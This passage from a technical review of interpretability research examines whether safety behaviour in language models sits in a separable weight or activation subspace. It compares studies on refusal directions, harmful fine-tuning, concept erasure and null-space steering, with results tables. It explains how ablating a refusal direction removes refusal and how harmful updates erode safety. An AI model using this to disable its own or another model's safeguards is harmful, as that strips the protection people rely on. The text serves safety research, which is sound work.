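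These numbers are weaker evidence against a stable core than they seem, because the measure is strict. Suppose each of ten regions has 100 weights, of which 80 belong to all ten regions and 20 belong to that region alone. The overlap is the 80 shared weights divided by the 280 distinct weights, or only 0.29, even though four-fifths of each region is the same. A sizeable stable core could therefore exist alongside weights that reflect the particular requests.

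Topic seems to account for some of the variation. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, datasets closer in meaning produced more similar regions. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.77 for the scores that Wei and colleagues used, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for a method that scores whole rows or columns of a matrix. Li and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency and don't dispute that the methods work in particular settings.

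### Mathematics and harm along the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues make the most extensive case against a safety subspace. They used five models with public base and chat versions: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the chat weights to get the alignment update, and took the update's leading output directions as the candidate safety subspace.

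They fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples. They projected each new update onto the candidate subspace and added back only the part inside it. One control used directions chosen at random from the alignment update's list, and another the leading directions of a random matrix. They measured mathematics by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having another language model score answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

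For both updates and all three kinds of subspace, the share of squared size that survived the projection rose in proportion to the number of directions kept. So the harmful update was not concentrated in the leading alignment directions, which it should have been if harmful training undid safety by reversing the alignment update.

The leading directions did have more effect on behaviour than random ones. These are the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, with the second control as the random case:

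| Model | GSM8K %, before → after full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47 → 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61 → 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74 → 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 → 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
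| Llama 2 7B | 20 → 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful behaviour equally, and that any change along them has a large effect. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger models, the leading directions raised harmfulness clearly more than random directions did, but changed mathematics scores by only a point either way, within the margin of error. Averaged over the five models, the leading directions' advantage over random ones was about 24% of the full update's effect on harmfulness and 9% of its effect on mathematics. The directions are evidently not exclusive to safety, but they may be somewhat specialised for it.

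The candidate subspace also contains more than safety, because chat training teaches more than refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on versions of the two Llama models that they had trained specifically for safety, and found the same pattern. But these versions are a weak test of where safety is located, because the training had only a modest effect. It lowered harmfulness from 4.13 to 3.41 in one model and from 4.27 to 3.54 in the other, whereas the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 1.74.

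### Removing the harmful part of a mixed update

The second experiment more closely resembles ablation. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update by projecting the update away from the leading alignment directions. They report that mathematical ability and harmfulness declined at similar rates as they removed more directions.

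The published table doesn't match this description. Its caption refers to projection onto the alignment directions, and the scores fit that. In Llama 2 7B, as the fraction of directions goes from 1% to 99%, GSM8K accuracy rises from 21% to 28% and harmfulness rises from 1.77 to 2.74. Removing 99% of the directions should have left the model close to its starting scores of 20% and 1.74. There are also smaller discrepancies, such as the GSM8K score for Qwen2.5 1.5B with half of the directions, which is 55% in the main text and 52% in the appendix.

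The table therefore supports the claim that both kinds of behaviour grow as more of the update is kept. The evidence for the claim about removal comes from the paper's plots and written description. In Llama 2 7B, the tabulated scores show no advantage for the leading directions, since harmfulness was 1.91 with a quarter of the directions, whether leading or random.

Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the changes in harmfulness in the two smaller Qwen models. MMLU scores stayed within about a point across all the projections, so a general loss of ability can't explain the changes. The models also refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests, so they hadn't become safer by refusing everything. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, projecting the update at one layer at a time didn't separate mathematics from harm at any of the ten layers tested.

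### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than the leading alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues computed the overlap score between the dominant subspaces of different updates. If alignment and harmful training changed the same safety mechanism in opposite ways, their updates should overlap the most, because reversing an update doesn't change its subspace. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates. The alignment–harmful pair didn't have the highest overlap at any layer of any model.

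Differences in how the updates were trained may explain part of this. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a company's much longer training of the base model. Updates with a common starting point could resemble each other whatever their content. This explanation is less convincing for the models trained specifically for safety, because their safety update started from the base model yet overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

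In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations instead of weights. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of competition mathematics and two of harmful text, and recorded the activation at the last generated token in every layer. The activations for mathematics and harmful prompts occupied overlapping subspaces, and in some cases they overlapped more than those for the two harmful datasets did with each other. The result held when they used earlier tokens, and when they replaced the mathematics with harmless prompts designed to test for refusals.

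This overlap is good evidence that the model has no separate region for harmful text, but weak evidence about a refusal direction. The method as described doesn't subtract the average activation first, so whatever all prompts have in common counts towards the overlap. Suppose every activation has a component of 10 along some common direction, and harmful prompts add a component of 1 along the refusal direction. Refusal accounts for about 1% of the squared length, so a subspace that captures 95% of the squared length can leave refusal out entirely.

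### Whether the findings conflict

Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues agree that the most influential safety components also matter for other tasks. Removing the top safety rank reduced Llama 2 to guessing, as expected if the leading directions serve many purposes. The two groups disagree about whether there are other components that matter for safety but not for other tasks. Wei and colleagues searched for such a remainder by excluding everything important for other tasks, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested leading directions without any such exclusion. A high overlap between large subspaces doesn't show whether the remainder exists. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 95 directions and are otherwise orthogonal have an overlap score of 0.95. If refusal depends on one of the five unshared directions in one subspace, ablating that direction leaves the other subspace intact.

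The existence of a single refusal direction doesn't contradict Ponkshe and colleagues either. In the example with strengths of 10 and 1, refusal was a minor part of the update, but ablating (0.8, −0.6) as the model runs would still remove refusal completely. Many matrices can each write a little along the same direction, so that direction can control refusal without dominating any of their updates. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a direction of this kind in the changes that safety training made to Llama 3 8B's activations. One dominant direction governed refusal, and several smaller ones represented other features.

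Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions give strong control over refusal in a given model, but they dispute that the directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. Their results don't imply that ablating one direction must do serious damage, so the small benchmark losses in the chat models of 2024 don't contradict those results.

Experiments on training also suggest that a few safety directions can be separated from other tasks at a particular moment. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied gradients, which determine how a training step changes the weights. Ten directions accounted for 85% to 90% of the squared size of the gradient for safety examples, compared with 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. When a training step for another task conflicted with safety, they removed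 the part of it that lay along the safety directions. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 84.7% on GSM8K and answered none of the harmful test requests. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 84.9% and answered 7.6% of the harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues recalculated the safety directions at each step, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues fixed them in advance from a completed update. The right directions to protect can change during training, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the proportional trade-off that Ponkshe and colleagues describe. The concentration of the safety gradient may also reflect the form of refusals more than safety itself, since refusals are short and similar, while solutions to mathematics problems vary.

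Gaining safety and losing it may also involve different directions. Perin and colleagues made Llama 2 7B safer with six ranks. But when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of a harmful update that lay along the top 1% of alignment directions, about 40 per matrix, harmfulness in the chat version of that model rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. The whole update raised it to 3.41, so most of the harm came through other directions. The freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It is therefore plausible that a small component supports refusal, but not that a subspace contains every change affecting safety.

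How separate the safety component is may depend on how developers train the model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares two kinds of safety training by measuring the largest cosine between the leading directions of the safety update and those of the original weights. This cosine was typically below 0.1 with low-rank training, which restricts each update to a few directions, and generally above 0.4 when training could change every weight freely. Low-rank training made larger changes to the weights but shifted activations on harmless prompts less. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites the weights in different coordinates to separate safety from new tasks, on the grounds that selecting components in the original coordinates may not be enough.

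These studies don't test the effects of ablating refusal. To test them directly, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same safety examples, one with low-rank training and one with full training, until both refused equally often. They could then ablate the refusal direction in each copy. If the copy with full training lost more arithmetic ability, at least part of the damage would come from how the model learned to refuse.

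## Interventions designed to leave other abilities intact

Projecting out a direction often changes activations more than necessary. A smaller change may be enough to stop later layers from using a concept, and it should do less damage to the model's other abilities. Much of the research on smaller changes comes from attempts to remove unwanted attributes, such as a person's gender in a system that sorts biographies by profession, or to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably.

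### The smallest change that hides a concept

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change to activations that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept. A linear classifier predicts a concept from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. They proved that no such classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

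One half of the proof shows that a linear classifier can't do better than a constant guess if every class has the same average activation. For the usual (convex) measures of error, replacing each activation with its class average never raises the classifier's average error. After that replacement, the classifier gets the same input every time, so its output is constant.

Many projections make the averages equal, including the ordinary one along the difference of means. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one with the smallest average squared change. For a concept with two classes, it simplifies to

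x' = x − d(w·(x − m))

where m is the average of all activations, d is the difference between the two class averages, and w is a readout scaled so that w·d = 1. If w pointed along d, this would be an ordinary projection centred on the average. LEACE instead makes w proportional to C⁻¹d, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation still moves along d, but the correlations between coordinates now affect how far it moves.

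Suppose a model reads biographies. Let z be +1 or −1 depending on the person's gender, and let t measure how formal the text is, with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no relation to gender. The model stores z and t as the activation (z + t, t). The average activations for the two genders are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so d lies along the first axis. Two biographies with a formality of 2 but different genders have the activations (3, 2) and (1, 2).

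Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so both activations become (0, 2). Here C has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and LEACE subtracts x₁ − x₂ from the first coordinate, so both activations become (2, 2). Both methods remove gender, but after LEACE a component that reads the first coordinate can still detect how formal the text is. The average squared change is 1 with LEACE and 2 with ordinary projection.

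LEACE also leaves the average activation unchanged, whereas plain ablation can remove a constant offset. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at each layer in turn to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, and also used it to reduce gender bias in BERT, an older language model. They report that LEACE's smaller change preserved performance substantially better than other methods that hid the concept just as completely.

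*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one group above another when their averages are equal. If one group scores 0, 0 and 3 and the other scores 1, 1 and 1, the averages match, but a random member of the second group scores higher than a random member of the first two-thirds of the time. Averages may also match overall but differ within parts of a task. For example, women's activations along some direction might be higher than men's among nurses and lower among surgeons. These differences can cancel when the two jobs are combined, but a later component that also has the person's job could recover their gender.

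### Concepts that are correlated with the task

LEACE kept all of the information about formality because formality was unrelated to gender. Suppose instead that one gender's biographies are more formal on average, so that t = 0.5z + s, where s is unrelated to gender and t still has a variance of 1. The activation is now (1.5z + s, 0.5z + s), and LEACE turns it into (s, s). Along with gender, LEACE has removed a quarter of the variance in formality. No linear erasure can avoid this loss, because formality now predicts gender, so any linear reading that still equalled t would reveal gender.

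The SPLINCE method, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyses, hides the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the correct answers for a task. If t is the correct answer in this example, SPLINCE preserves the covariance by enlarging what remains of the formality signal, but this doesn't restore the missing quarter. If the concept and the correct answer vary with the activations along exactly the same direction, it is impossible to both hide the concept and preserve the covariance.

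Methods that rely on a trained classifier can remove information that the main task needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, analysed a common procedure that trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and repeats both steps. They prove that the classifier may give weight to features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. If the task features happen to sort those examples correctly, giving these features some weight widens the margin.

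Their illustration has one coordinate for profession and one for gender. Suppose the gender classifier's direction should be (0, 1) but has tilted to (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession but different genders have the activations (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2). Projecting out the tilted direction turns these into (−0.64, 0.48) and (1.28, −0.96). A profession classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate assigned both people the same profession before the projection, but assigns them different professions afterward. All the activations also lie on a single line after this step, so another round would delete whatever is left.

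In experiments on synthetic data and several kinds of text, Kumar and colleagues found that the procedure removed more of the task's features as the task became more strongly correlated with the concept, until the main classifier did no better than chance. The procedure also damaged a classifier that hadn't used the concept. A drop in accuracy after the procedure is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the concept.

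Some of this damage is easy to prevent. If formality and gender are correlated only in the researchers' examples, a more balanced set would remove the correlation, and LEACE would leave formality intact. If they are correlated in the texts the model will process, a balanced set gives a gender direction less mixed with formality, but a linear classifier could still use the remaining formality signal to guess gender on those texts.

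### Steering that hardly affects ordinary prompts

Another way to limit damage is to intervene only on the prompts that need it. Adding a refusal direction to every activation makes a model better at refusing harmful requests that users have disguised, but it also makes the model refuse harmless ones and get worse at other tasks. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced this fixed addition with one that depends on the activation:

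x' = x + λΔx

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix that the researchers fit to data. They put activations from ordinary prompts into the columns of a matrix H and required that

ΔH = 0

Under the null-space condition, the steering term is zero for every activation in H. For harmful prompts, Δ was chosen to bring Δx as close as possible to the refusal direction.

To meet both requirements, the method defines Δ as a product MP. P projects activations onto directions in which ordinary prompts have no component, and M maps the result to the refusal direction. For example, suppose ordinary activations lie along (1, 0), while activations from harmful prompts also have a component of 1 along (0, 1). P keeps only the second coordinate. An ordinary activation of (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) and is not steered. An activation of (3, 1) from a harmful prompt becomes (0, 1), which M maps to the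 refusal direction.

Real activations have a small component along almost every direction, so the condition holds only approximately. Sheng and colleagues collected about 14,000 ordinary prompts, ranked the directions by their share of the activations' squared length, and treated the bottom 60% as unused.

They tested three models on four tasks, which were answering safe questions that look dangerous, following general instructions, and solving 100 problems each from GSM8K and a set of competition mathematics. The utility score is the average of the four results:

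| Model | Utility, unsteered | Utility, plain refusal vector | Utility, with constraint | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, plain refusal vector | GSM8K, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 | 81 | 65 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 | 96 | 1 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 | 79 | 0 | 79 |

With only 100 problems, a three-point change on GSM8K could easily be chance, but the effect of the constraint is far too large to be. The constraint reduced safety only slightly. The constrained version refused over 90% of disguised harmful requests in all three models, compared with nearly 100% with the plain vector and 21% to 49% without steering.

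The plain vector seems to have damaged Llama and Qwen in different ways. Llama answered only 4% of the safe questions that look dangerous but still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems, so much of its loss came from refusing too often. Qwen answered 72% of those questions yet solved only 1% of the problems. A model is unlikely to refuse arithmetic more readily than questions that sound dangerous, so Qwen had probably lost some ability as well.

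A cruder way to protect ordinary prompts is to add the refusal vector only when an activation resembles those produced by harmful prompts. When Sheng and colleagues tested such a method, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests. They traced Llama's failure to the method's threshold, which classified most of the mathematics problems as harmful.

The null-space constraint can fail too, because it protects only the directions that the sample of ordinary prompts covers. With 3,000 prompts instead of 14,000, Llama's utility score fell from 67.3 to 52.9. It answered 58% of safe but dangerous-looking questions, down from 91%, while its GSM8K score fell only from 84 to 78. Leaving all mathematics out of the full sample had much less effect, with the GSM8K score staying at 84 in Llama and falling from 95 to 91 in Qwen. Even without mathematical examples, the protected directions contained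 about 92% of the squared length of activations on mathematics problems, compared with 97% when the sample included them.

Requiring a change of nearly zero is stricter than requiring orthogonality, because it leaves later layers almost no change to carry into an ability's directions. Sheng and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, in which ablation has caused some of the larger losses.

### Removing part of a steering vector

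Conversely, steering a model towards an unrelated behaviour can weaken its refusals. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) looked for the part of a steering vector that causes this. They used vectors for three behaviours (accepting correction, seeking power and describing oneself as an AI) in three chat models. For each vector, they learned a single direction by gradient descent, projected it out of the vector, and rescaled the result to the vector's original length.

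The search rewarded directions whose removal made the steered model more likely to refuse harmful requests, under two constraints. The model's answers on the target behaviour had to stay close to those it gave with the original vector, and it could not refuse harmless requests more often. Whenever a direction broke a constraint, the search gave that constraint more weight.

These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three behaviours, with the requests either unchanged or disguised in one of six ways:

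| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction projected out of the vector | Learned direction projected out of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

On average, the corrected vectors changed the target behaviour 105% as much as the originals did in the smaller Qwen model, 88% as much in the larger one and 113% as much in Llama.

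A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction can apparently predict a loss of safety without identifying the part of the vector that causes it. Li and Kasneci cite an earlier study in which the cosine between the two predicted how much the steering would reduce safety. Yet projecting the refusal direction out of the vector recovered little of the lost safety in two of the three models.

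Li and Kasneci plausibly conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. However, the corrected vectors made the two Qwen models safer than they were with no steering, so these vectors must themselves encourage refusal. The search favoured such vectors, so what it removed may not be a distinct harmful component. The results also depended heavily on the two constraints. For one behaviour in Llama, dropping both raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 percentage points, and the behaviour score fell by 4.15 on a ten-point scale instead of rising by 1.75.

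The correction didn't repair damage to general abilities. The original vectors lowered Llama's GSM8K score of 81.9 by 3.3 to 6.8 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 3.9 to 7.2. The search had no constraint on arithmetic, so nothing made it remove whatever was harming arithmetic.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, divided steering vectors according to how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. They measured sensitivity by curvature, the rate at which the slope of an error changes. Suppose a vector has components a and b along two directions, and the error is 50a² + 0.5b². The curvature is 100 along the first direction and 1 along the second. For the vector (0.2, 0.98), only 4% of the squared length lies along the first direction, but that part contributes about 81% of the error (2 out of 2.48).

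In the experiment, the error was low when the model gave a high probability to a first word typical of the desired behaviour. Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 most sensitive directions from 12 prompts and removed them from the steering vector. They did this for four behaviours in three models, at three layers per model, for a total of 36 cases. The part they removed typically accounted for 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length.

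They report that steering along this small part alone pushed behaviour the wrong way in all 36 cases, on 53% to 100% of inputs. The lower figures are not impressive, since random directions typically scored 60% to 86% on the same measure. The tests on longer outputs are more convincing. Removing the sensitive part improved the result in all 25 cases tested, including those where the goal was to strengthen refusal of harmful requests:

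| Model | Refusals, unsteered | Refusals, original vector | Refusals, sensitive part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The original difference-of-means vectors were meant to make the models safer but made them less safe. Each figure comes from 50 outputs, so differences of a few points could be chance, but most of the differences are much larger.

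The sensitive directions barely overlapped with the directions along which activations vary most. The principal angles between the two 15-dimensional subspaces had an average cosine of 0.077, about the same as for random subspaces. Researchers often estimate a capability subspace from the directions of greatest variation, and an overlap score based on that estimate could miss the directions where a small change does the most harm. However, Azizi and colleagues measured the intended behaviours, so their results don't show how much arithmetic ability or general knowledge the correction would preserve.

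### Complete removal or full protection

If an unwanted behaviour and a useful ability really do share a direction, no choice of projection can remove all of one and keep all of the other. Suppose that an unwanted attribute lies along

r = cs + √(1 − c²)p

where s is a direction that the ability needs, p is an orthogonal direction that it doesn't need, and c is the cosine between r and s. To protect the ability completely, researchers could project out only p. An attribute of strength a, stored as ar, would then become acs, and a component that reads along r would get ac² instead of a.

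Complete protection therefore leaves a fraction c² of the attribute in place. Complete removal would take the same fraction from a value stored and read along s. If the cosine c is 0.2, the fraction is 4%, which may not matter. If c is 0.8, the fraction is 64%, and the attribute would probably still influence the model's behaviour.

Sheng and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off when they changed how many directions counted as unused. These are the results for Llama:

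| Share of directions treated as unused | Disguised harmful requests refused | Utility | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 67.4 | 81 |
| 30% | 92% | 67.3 | 80 |
| 90% | 98% | 63.4 | 78 |
| 99% | 99% | 42.1 | 33 |

Going from 10% to 30% raised safety by ten points with almost no loss, while going from 90% to 99% raised it by about one point and cut the GSM8K score by more than half. Li and Kasneci also found a trade-off when they varied how closely the corrected vector had to match the original. In the larger Qwen model, the original power-seeking vector raised the behaviour score by 1.64. Under the tightest limit, the corrected vector raised it by 1.52, and harmful requests succeeded 2.7 percentage points less often than without steering. Under the loosest limit, it raised the score by only 0.65, and harmful requests succeeded 4.0 points less often.

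Damage from a bad estimate is different, because correcting the estimate doesn't require giving up any of the intended effect. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such damage by estimating steering vectors for ten concepts from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. For comparison, they also estimated the vectors from examples with a natural mix of topics. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following instructions and reading fluently.

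With the skewed examples, the score for a plain difference of means fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. Deleting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583. Xenos and colleagues also tested a filter that needs no topic labels and keeps the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. With the filter, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543, about 12% lower than the filter achieved with balanced examples. These corrections avoided nearly all of the damage, and the text still expressed the concept.

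Even when a direction is shared, a different type of intervention may avoid some of the damage. AlphaSteer does better than a fixed vector because harmful requests and arithmetic problems usually arrive in different prompts, so it can steer one and leave the other alone. That advantage shrinks when a single prompt has features of both. When Sheng and colleagues extended steering from 10% to 99% of the directions, the share of safe but dangerous-looking questions that Llama answered fell from 93% to 78%. Removing bias without other damage is harder still, because a model that sorts biographies has to ignore gender and recognise the profession in the same text.
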